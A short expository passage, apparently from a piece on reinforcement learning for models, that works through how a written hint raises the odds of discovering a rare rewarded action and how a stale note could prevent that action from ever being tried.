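A sentence can suggest an action the learner would almost never have tried. Suppose an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the hammer and winning, and attempts come in groups of 16. By the count above, the model needs about 35,000 attempts to have an even chance of learning. A written hint that raised the chance to 1 in 50 would reduce that to about 2,000. But if a note left over from one bad experience stopped the model from ever trying the hammer, no amount of reward training would teach it to use one.
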